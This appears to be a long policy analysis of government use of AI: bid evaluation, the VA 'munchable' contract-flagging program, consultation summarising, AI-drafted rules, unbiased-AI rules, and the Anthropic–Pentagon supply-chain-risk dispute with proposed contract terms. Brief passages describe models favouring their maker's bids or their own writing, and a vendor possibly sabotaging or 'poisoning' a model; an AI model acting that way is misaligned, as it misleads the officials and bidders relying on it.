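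Rules that distinguish between kinds of target remove much of the conflict between speed and limits. A supervised system can shoot down incoming drones without a person approving each shot, and an officer can decide quickly about a launcher that is about to fire. The school in Minab was a building, so its location was fixed. Even if commanders wanted to hit a thousand places on the first day, before Iran could disperse its forces, they could have had each fixed site checked in the weeks before. A statute or an access agreement that required a recent check of every fixed target would have slowed them very little.

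## Procurement decisions and policy analysis

Models that rank bids for school meals or sort letters from the public affect which firms get public money and what rules people live under. Because their mistakes don't endanger lives, a busy office may start using one without asking a lawyer. A human evaluator who marks down plainly written bids harms only the firms in the few competitions she judges, but if 400 buying offices share a model with the same bias, firms that can't afford a professional bid writer lose a few points every time, and nobody looking at a single competition would notice. Many of these uses may also fall outside OMB's rules on high-impact AI, which leaves the access agreement to set the safeguards.

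### What bidders are owed

An agency buying school meals might announce that price counts for 40% of the score, quality for 50% and delivery for 10%. It must then apply those criteria to every bid, treat the bidders equally and be able to explain the result. FAR Part 15 also requires American agencies to keep records that can support the award if a losing bidder protests, according to George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026). European Union law imposes similar duties. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 generally entitles bidders to a written summary of how the authority assessed their bids, and gives them eight working days to object before the authority signs the contract.

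A model can easily cause an agency to breach these duties. It may give a bid credit for a polished plan to cut carbon emissions even though the criteria don't mention emissions, or score the same bid 78 in one run and 71 in the next. The agency can give the model one criterion at a time, use the same version and instructions for every bid, and repeat the run with the bids in a different order. If the ranking changes, the scores aren't reliable enough to use.

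Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule covers AI in bid evaluation. Some agencies still tell bidders that they may use it. US Special Operations Command announced that it might use AI to summarise proposals and highlight strengths and weaknesses, with officials making all final judgments, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* But National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may also be using chatbots that the solicitation never mentions.

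A losing American bidder can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. One contractor has sued over a $450 million Army award, alleging that the decision rested on "a classic AI hallucination". Smalley (2026), in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, expects many more such cases, though he works for a company that sells AI to the military. In June 2026 federal officials proposed giving a redacted copy of the award decision to some firms that protest directly to an agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). That copy would not help a caterer if the model's summary missed the food safety certificate on page 212 of its bid and the decision document left the summary out. An access agreement should require the agency to keep each summary and show each bidder the part about its own bid.

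### When the model's maker is a bidder

According to MeriTalk, GSA has signed deals for AI products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others while studying how AI is changing the evaluation of proposals. An agency could therefore use a model to evaluate a bid from the model's own maker or from a rival. The model could favour its maker even if nobody at the company rigged it, because training on the maker's documents may give it more information about the maker's products and lead it to describe them more favourably.

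American procurement rules have long barred a contractor from evaluating its own offer, or a competitor's, without safeguards. Officials wrote them with human consultants in mind, and it is unclear whether licensing a model counts as hiring its maker to evaluate bids. The access agreement should settle this:

> Each bidder shall name the developer of every model in its offer. The agency shall not use a model to score, rank or summarise the bids if the model's developer, or a competitor of that developer, stands to gain from any of them.

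GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have let the government request documents on a system's known biases, including commercial ones, though a vendor can disclose only the biases it has found.

An agency can partly check a model's assessment of bids by using a second model from another company. An official should read the relevant pages of any bid on which the two disagree. Agreement doesn't rule out a fault that both models share, and the second company may also be a bidder. The agency can also replace company names with "Bidder A" and "Bidder B" and see whether the scores change, although a model may recognise a product from its description. For purchases of AI itself, excluding models from scoring is the safest of these options. Governments could still use models to score most other bids, since AI is a small part of what they buy.

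Bidders use models as well. The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) warns that generative AI can now draft most of a proposal, and describes an "overwhelming increase" in low-rated submissions where the opening round asks for only a short text. An agency may well use a model to review them. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that some models score their own writing above other text that people consider equally good. A firm might therefore gain an advantage by writing its bid with the same model the agency uses to evaluate it.

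### The contracts marked "munchable"

In March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had 30 days to review its contracts under an order from President Trump. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program to find contracts the VA could cancel. He had no background in government or health care. ProPublica reports that he finished the first version on his second day. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that they could be cancelled.

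ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts in AI and procurement. The table matches some of their criticisms to the mistakes.

| What the model got | What it got wrong |
|---|---|
| The first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words | It flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after finding none of the contract's details |
| An order to extract each contract's value from the text | It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 |
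| An order to spare "direct patient care", with little on what that care depends on | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
| A list of jobs that staff could supposedly do themselves | It flagged more than 500 contracts on this ground, during a hiring freeze |

Lavingia had to use an older OpenAI model that the department already had under contract. A current model could read each contract in full and would probably misread fewer values, although the correct values were already in a public database. It would still lack information about which services a particular hospital can do without. ProPublica found that every time the model's instructions were revised to correct past errors, the aim was to make it flag more contracts.

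Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". He and the department say that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. But employees said they had only hours to defend some contracts in an earlier round of cuts, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. At least two dozen of the flagged contracts were later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Officials might have cancelled the same contracts without the model.

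Outsiders can't establish exactly which contracts the department cancelled. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655, dozens more than the department's own lists showed, according to ProPublica. A log of each flag and its outcome would have helped settle the number. A specification could also have required staff to check 100 flagged contracts by hand before anyone used the list. They would have noticed that more than a thousand contracts were listed with the same value.

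### Summarising, forecasting, drafting and deciding

"Policy analysis" is too broad a phrase for a purpose clause. For a ministry considering a ban on junk-food advertising, it could mean any of these tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Likely error | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Sorts the public's letters about the ban | Loses a rare but important objection | Officials read a sample of the letters |
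| Forecasting | Estimates the effect on children's diets | Presents a guess as a measurement | Analysts rerun the calculation with other assumptions |
| Drafting | Writes the regulation | Cites a power the ministry doesn't have | A lawyer traces each provision to its source |
| Deciding | Chooses whether to impose the ban | Leaves nobody answerable for the choice | None; the minister must decide |

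Officials can slip from one task to another in a single request. If an official asks for "the three best options", the model discards all the others before the minister sees the list. The specification should require the model to show which options it left out and why.

### Sorting 50,000 responses

The British government has published results from its own trials of summarising. It built Consult, a tool that sorts written answers to public consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the technology ministry's record of the tool, the software first works out whether each response agrees with a proposal. It then generates topics, merges those that overlap, rewords them neutrally and matches them to the responses.

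The tool's first live trial, in Scotland, covered more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the tool's themes and also read every response. The UK Government reports that the tool and the human reviewer agreed most of the time, and that their disagreements barely affected how the themes ranked.

A larger test used more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult grouped them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). The tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, compared with 55% agreement between two human teams.

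These are good results, and they show how inconsistent human sorting is. But the two percentages may not be comparable. If the analysts saw the tool's answer before giving their own, they would tend to accept it, while two teams working separately wouldn't influence each other. And if 22 hours was the total staff time, that is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread more than a small share.

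A disagreement rate of 17% would affect about 8,500 of 50,000 responses. The ranking of themes hardly changes if those are scattered at random, but the ministry may miss what people who write poor English think if most of them come from that group. One engineer's explanation of why a proposed valve would burst also matters more than 5,000 copies of a campaign letter, because a consultation isn't a vote. British courts expect officials to consider responses conscientiously, and American agencies must answer significant comments on proposed rules. The specification should therefore require officials to read a random sample, every response the tool couldn't place, and every response that raises a safety or legal problem.

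### Rules drafted in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

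At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The sample it produced resembled an official notice but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. It had lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office, which left fewer people to catch mistakes.

Speed is valuable when an old rule blocks a safer design. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism. A model could compare a draft with existing rules, or find every regulation that uses an outdated test.

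The presenter also reportedly dismissed most of the preamble, the explanation printed with a rule, as "word salad". Courts read the preamble to learn why the agency acted, so it is a poor place for text that nobody has thought through.

### Reasons, discretion and records

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts can strike down an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials hadn't adequately explained the decision or considered requiring airbags alone. Courts judge an action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. A model can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision, including one that officials made on other grounds, so the agency should record its own reasons before asking a model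 to polish them.

Public bodies in Britain have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but many statutes require reasons, and courts often require them as a matter of fairness. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions.

An agency is responsible for the reasons it gives for a decision, even when a model generated them. Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government over humanities grants it had cancelled after DOGE employees consulted ChatGPT. She found no evidence that the employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, and wrote that ChatGPT and the government are not "distinct actors for constitutional purposes", according to the Miami Herald.

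The law also often requires a particular official to make the decision. The US federal rule on choosing a winning bid, which the Yale Journal on Regulation quotes, lets the official use other people's analyses but requires the choice to be her "independent judgment". British ministers can act through their civil servants, but that principle developed for people, and it is uncertain whether it extends to software. In 2018 an Australian appeal court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

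A losing bidder will struggle to prove that an official merely accepted the model's ranking, because American courts rarely let anyone question officials about their reasoning. The Energy Department's standard clause helps a little by having contractors acknowledge that outputs are "advisory only". The agreement could go further by requiring the official to write her own assessment of the leading bids before seeing the model's.

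Prompts may show what really happened, and public records law can cover them. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT exchanges in which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked which podcasts he should appear on. But in Britain and the United States, officials can withhold bidders' trade secrets and some material about how they form policy.

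Under GSA's drafts, the government owns the prompts, so a vendor couldn't withhold them as its own property. But a records request can only produce records that still exist, so the agency should save the prompts, the outputs and the official's edits in the file for each decision.

### The unbiased AI principles

A summary or draft can also have a political slant, and the Trump administration has made rules against this for federal purchases. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The instructions to agencies came in December from OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. They set two principles for language models:

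- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under the OMB memo, vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the system prompt, but should avoid demanding model weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

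The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns this into a contract clause. Contractors must recheck their systems every year, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a failure. The clause is stricter than OMB's rule about developers' intentions because it forbids a model to "systematically favor or disfavor" any viewpoint by default, which a vendor could violate by accident.

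Both texts suggest testing with prompt pairs. For example, a tester asks for the best case for raising a fuel tax and then the best case for cutting it, and compares the answers for length, quality and warnings. Reviewers with different politics should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they had to choose the better answer in each of 200 pairs and the model had no lean, they would choose a given political side's answer in about 86 to 114 pairs 95% of the time. Choosing one side's answer in 130 pairs would be good evidence of a slant.

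Testing whether a model treats opposing positions as equally strong works for questions of value but not for questions of fact. A model that treats "vaccines cause autism" and its denial as equally strong would pass this neutrality test, even though the claim is false. The tester has to separate the two kinds of question first, and political disputes are often about which questions have a factual answer.

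Critics' main objection is that the buyer could use these rules to shape a model's views. GSA's March draft gave this objection some support, because its only example of a dogma was "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", a cause the administration opposes. The draft also let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to disclose, so a vendor could have lost a contract without knowing which answers had failed. GSA's June revision dropped the example, according to Crowell & Moring. It also promised vendors written notice of a failure, an explanation and a chance to fix it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the draft, including to the principles.

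The government can fairly reply that every customer specifies what it buys, and that a model used by civil servants shouldn't campaign for either party. That argument is persuasive for the government's own copy, but vendors usually sell the same model to everyone. If a vendor retrains its model to keep a federal contract, the answers that schools and newspapers get may change too.

The agency can reduce this risk by asking for changes to the system prompt on its own accounts, which leaves the public version unchanged. It should also publish sample test questions before it buys. It should keep the rest secret until after the test, so that vendors can't train for them, and then release them with the results. Voters and rival parties could then see whether officials were testing for neutrality or for agreement with the president.

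## Disputes, suspension and termination

An agency can end the contract if it finds a political slant in the model and the vendor won't correct it. But under the default in American procurement law, a vendor usually has to keep serving an agency while complaining about its conduct, even if the agency is using the model to profile protesters. A vendor that wants a different rule has to negotiate it before signing.

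### Remedies in an ordinary contract

Most federal contracts let the agency terminate for convenience, which means it can end the work even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The agency pays for what the vendor has delivered and for the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest. If a two-year, $12 million licence ended after six months, the vendor would get about $3 million plus its winding-up costs. Judges rarely overturn such a decision unless the agency acted in bad faith. If the vendor has broken the agreement, the agency can instead terminate for cause and may charge the vendor the extra cost of a replacement.

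The vendor has no matching right. The standard disputes clause requires it to keep performing while the two sides argue. It sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide or, for claims above $100,000, to name a date for deciding. The vendor can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. If it stops work in the meantime, it is probably in breach. GSA's standard terms for commercial software have long applied the same rule to licences, so a vendor that thinks an agency has broken the terms can't suspend the agency's access.

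This rule works for a fuel supplier because an army can't wait for a judge to settle the price of diesel, and money paid two years later makes up for most of the supplier's loss. It works poorly for a model vendor because the people harmed by a forbidden use are outside the contract, and the vendor may have lost no money.

Under an other transaction agreement, these rules don't apply automatically. The parties can agree to let the vendor suspend a use, terminate the agreement on 30 days' notice or take a dispute to an arbitrator. This is how OpenAI could have the right it says it has to terminate its Pentagon deal. But if the agreement doesn't cover disputes, the vendor may not know which court could hear its claim. A vendor that sells through an integrator is in a weaker position under either kind of contract, because it generally has a claim only against the integrator.

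Termination also can't reverse a use that has already happened. An agency that has built forty profiles of people in Michigan owns them and keeps them after the contract ends, and a military strike can't be undone. Some duties should therefore outlast the agreement, including sealing the results of a forbidden use, keeping the logs and letting an inspector general read them.

### From the 2025 agreement to the designation

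Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good when the Pentagon awarded the company its two-year agreement in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military users was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

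In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. From December to March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

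Two episodes worried Pentagon officials. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify this as the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

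On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, to compel the company to provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI signed its own terms for classified networks the same day.

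Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, in two letters citing different statutes. The Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon nevertheless ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

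### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress assigned review of the two statutes to different courts. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked both social media orders and one of the designations. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

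On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In June the Pentagon reviewed its designation and upheld it.

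Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public by early December, so the second designation remains in force.

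### Two statutes and two results

Both statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier after finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in whom they cover and what that person might do.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
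| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Advance notice, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district courts | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck the designation down | The panel upheld it, 2–1 |

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and she found no basis for thinking it would commit sabotage. The Pentagon's case relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered, or even see the military's prompts. The government then dropped that argument and warned that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon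 tests each new version and decides when to install it. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

She also found procedural faults. Hegseth had asserted that nothing less drastic would work, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. On the constitutional claims, she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

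Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, which had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 but was applying the broader 2018 law. He held that under that law a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. Freezing the current version would not solve the problem, because the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than examine every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later put its objections to the Pentagon and lost.

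In her dissent, Henderson pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She took the word to mean deliberate and deceptive interference, which would exclude a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk designation.

The wording of the statutes explains why the two courts differed on what counts as a risk, but not why they differed on speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term, while Lin found that a refusal alone would not have led to these penalties. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the two social media orders, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology, so she had stronger evidence of retaliation.

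Henderson's reading seems the better one, because every developer shapes its model through training. OpenAI can also update the classifiers around its Pentagon system. If motive doesn't matter, the main difference between a trusted supplier and a designated one may be that the trusted one signed. The majority's concern about future versions was reasonable, since a test may miss a refusal that appears only in a rare wartime situation, but that concern applies to every vendor. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

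British law gives a supplier more warning. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister who intends to put a company on the national debarment list, including on national security grounds, must notify the company and then wait eight working days. During that time, the company can ask a court to suspend the decision.

### The "pattern of conduct" rule

While both cases were pending, Trump created a milder and more general penalty in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy. The obvious means is termination for convenience, which ends the contract without labeling the company a danger to the country or stopping other customers from buying its products.

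Much depends on what officials count as a pattern. Secretly weakening a model for three agencies would clearly qualify, but a vendor that asked three agencies for the same ban on surveillance, and walked away when they refused, has arguably only negotiated. An agreement can reduce this doubt by recording that the agency knows of and has approved each limit, and that proposing a limit or filing a claim is not a breach.

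The memorandum's one-year exceptions let an agency keep using a model it still needs. But a vendor with such an exception has to plan for losing the contract when the exception ends, and may be reluctant to assign its best engineers to the work.

The First Amendment also limits the rule. Courts have long protected contractors from losing government work because of their opinions. During the California case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Her order makes clear that they could not.

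### What each side could threaten

The Pentagon's strongest threat affected customers with no connection to the military. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government pointed to the company's growth that spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force.

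Much of this pressure came from a ban that the government later admitted had no legal basis. Wiley reports that the government's lawyers told the court in March that military contractors could use Claude for their other work. They could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. By then many contractors were already reviewing or trying to end their reliance on Claude, because it was too risky to wait and see whether Hegseth meant what he had posted.

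Anthropic also had some power because its model was hard to replace. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the military's classified networks at the start of 2026. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and his threat to compel supply made sense only if the Pentagon needed it. When the war with Iran began the day after the ban, Claude was reportedly running inside Maven. The government gave itself six months to stop using Claude, even though it had called Anthropic a danger, and by April officials were discussing work with Mythos.

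But Anthropic could do little with this power, because it couldn't see or block forbidden uses and had already promised a smooth handover. Its refusal also gave rivals such as OpenAI an opportunity. Dependence on one model may even have made the dispute worse, since officials who fear losing a tool in wartime have more reason to threaten its supplier.

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return of the same tensions. But the earlier dispute ended more quietly, because Google let its contract run out and the Pentagon found other suppliers without designating the company a risk.

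### Terms that could prevent a break

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about new terms, and a disputes clause can't make two sides agree on those. Better exit terms could still have kept the failed negotiation from leading to a federal ban. Five terms would help, though each has drawbacks for both sides.

| Term | Cost to the agency | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute step with deadlines | Officials must explain a use that may be secret | It must wait while the use may continue |
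| Neutral with a security clearance | Fees, and some loss of control | Fees, and the risk of losing on a limit it thinks essential |
| Suspension of one use | A unit may lose a tool in the middle of a job | It keeps serving an agency it no longer trusts |
| Transition period | Paying for two systems at once | Keeping staff on work that is ending |
| Second supplier | Testing, connecting and training staff twice | Fewer orders and less bargaining power |

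The first three could go into a single clause:

> A party that believes the other has broken this agreement shall notify the other's named official in writing, and the two shall meet within two working days. If they have not settled the matter after ten working days, either may refer it to the neutral. The neutral shall decide within ten more working days whether the disputed use may continue until a board or court rules. All other uses shall continue.

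A retired judge or former inspector general could serve as the neutral. The parties should choose and clear this person when they sign, because a new clearance can take months. The Pentagon would probably never let an outsider halt a live operation. For those cases, the defense secretary could overrule the neutral in writing and send a copy to the armed services committees, so that Congress would know when the vendor had lost even though the neutral agreed with it.

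A similar rule could replace the telephone call that alarmed Michael. In an emergency, an officer could go beyond a limit without asking the company and report it to the neutral within 24 hours. The military would no longer have to fear that a supplier might not answer the phone, but a forbidden use could happen once before anyone outside the military reviewed it. The parties may want to exclude uses such as autonomous killing from this rule.

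The agreement should specify whether a disputed use continues during the first twenty days or so, before the neutral decides. A sensible test is which mistake the parties could correct later. The agency can pause a disputed analysis of residents' location data and lose only time, but it should keep using software that warns a base of incoming missiles. The agency's administrators can suspend a use by removing one unit's access, so the vendor does not need the kind of switch that NSPM-11 forbids. The vendor would have to rely on the logs to confirm that the unit had stopped.

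A suspension clause might also make a designation harder to defend. Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was available, and suspending one use under the contract would be an obvious alternative. But the clause would be no guarantee, because the D.C. Circuit majority readily accepted a complete break, and a contract can't take away a power that Congress has given the secretary.

The transition period should be long enough for the agency to replace the model. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days, a reasonable starting point for a system that many units use. During that time the vendor would keep the service running at the agreed price and help move the agency's instructions, tests and stored results to the new model. The disputed use should stay suspended. Otherwise the vendor would spend six months supporting a use it had refused. If the replacement costs $1 million a month,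 running both models during the transition could cost the agency up to $6 million extra. Britain's model contract for large government services already requires suppliers to maintain an exit plan from early in the contract.

A second supplier protects the agency only if it is ready to take over. Staff could send a tenth of their ordinary work to the second model to learn its faults before they depend on it. The model should come from a different developer, because two integrators selling the same model would both lose it if the developer withdrew it, and it should preferably run on a different cloud. Large departments can afford this, and GSA could hold a shared backup contract for small ones. The main supplier would lose some leverage, but it would also risk less by refusing a task, since an agency with a working alternative can move that task and keep the rest of the contract in place.
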